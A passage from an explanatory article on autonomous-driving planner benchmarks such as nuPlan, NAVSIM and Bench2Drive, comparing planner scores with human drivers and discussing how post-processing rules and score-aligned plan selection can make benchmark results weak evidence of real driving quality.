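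Hand-written rules that adjust a finished plan can have the same problem. On nuPlan, post-processing raised the score of PLUTO, an imitation planner, from 88.89 to 92.88. Zheng and colleagues also tested PLUTO on 200 hours of data from a delivery vehicle, which is smaller and slower and often uses bicycle lanes. There, the same kind of post-processing lowered its score from 87.77 to 83.49, which they attribute to design choices tailored to nuPlan. But GameFormer, another planner, improved from 22.41 to 51.35 on the delivery data with its own adjustments.

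Diffusion Planner with added rules scored 94.26 on nuPlan, higher than the 93.53 for replaying the human driver's own trajectory. The rules shift the plan in various ways, score each version and keep the best. Their scoring method comes from the same rule-based planner as NAVSIM's score, which is a faster version of nuPlan's. Because the planner chose its plans using something close to the test's own scoring, beating the human score is weak evidence that it drives better than a person.

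Su and colleagues found a case where the less comfortable ride scored higher. They compared guidance with a filter that pushes a finished plan back onto the road. The filter scored one to three points higher, but it bent plans abruptly where they left the road, sometimes moving them by more than two metres. One comfort measure fell by five to seven points with the filter and by at most two with guidance. Passengers would feel the sudden change of direction, but comfort has too little weight in the formula to affect the ranking.

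NAVSIM compared its score with results from longer, closed-loop drives for 151 planners. The score predicted closed-loop results better than the usual measure, distance from the human trajectory. However, the learned planners had all learned from recordings and not from the score. Laidlaw and colleagues' theory suggests that a correlation measured on such planners may weaken once others start to maximise the score. NAVSIM itself warns that a high score doesn't always mean good closed-loop driving, and recommends also testing in simulators such as CARLA.

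### Where the benchmarks stand in late 2026

On the first version of NAVSIM, planners score almost as high as human drivers. A planner in *Driving on Registers* (2026) reached 94.6, against 94.8 for the human drivers. The human score is high partly because the designers left out scenes in which the human trajectory scored below 80. On the ordinary scenes of the second version, SimWAM scored 90.2 before reinforcement learning, and the human drivers scored 90.3.

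These numbers are weak evidence of how the planner would perform on longer drives. *S2Planner* (2026) points out that the planner sees the scene only once and that nobody reacts to it. The score can therefore miss drift that builds up over time.

The hard scenes are far from solved. The planner is also tested on artificial follow-up scenes in which the car starts from a shifted or rotated position, and the benchmark multiplies the scores from the two stages. The best planner in Su and colleagues' comparison, DriveVLA-M0, scored 47.0. It collided and left the road less often than SimWAM but made less progress, with progress scores of 73.8 and 65.5 in the two stages against SimWAM's 83.8 and 86.3. In easy scenes, the formula rewards a planner for driving further than a human would, but more cautious driving scores better in hard scenes because a single mistake can reduce the score to zero.

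In nuPlan's 15-second closed-loop runs, reacting vehicles follow a simple rule for keeping their distance, according to *CoPlanner* (2025). In that traffic, CorrectionPlanner scored 85.19 on the standard set of scenes, and Diffusion Planner scored 82.80 without added rules. Jaeger and colleagues' policy, which learned without demonstrations, and a rule-based planner each scored more than 90. Combining demonstrations with a reward has therefore improved on imitation, but it has not produced the best scores on this benchmark.

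Those scores also depend on whether the simulated traffic reacts to the car being tested. Replaying the human driver's trajectory scores 93.53 when the other vehicles repeat their recorded movements, but only 80.32 when they react, because the replayed car can't respond if they behave differently. So a planner that scores above 80.32 with reactive traffic has not necessarily driven better than a person would have.

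Bench2Drive tests planners that work from raw sensor data in CARLA, on 220 routes covering 44 kinds of scenario, according to *SparseDriveV2* (2026). Its success rate is stricter than NAVSIM's average because a route counts as a success only if the car arrives in time without breaking any traffic rule (*DriveDPO*, 2025).

Carmakers are taking part in this research. Mercedes-Benz engineers worked on G2DP, XPENG staff on CorrectionPlanner, Porsche staff on the racing policies and a Dongfeng research institute on SimWAM. These papers describe experiments in simulators and on recorded data. They show which methods the companies are exploring, but the companies' cars may not use them on the road.
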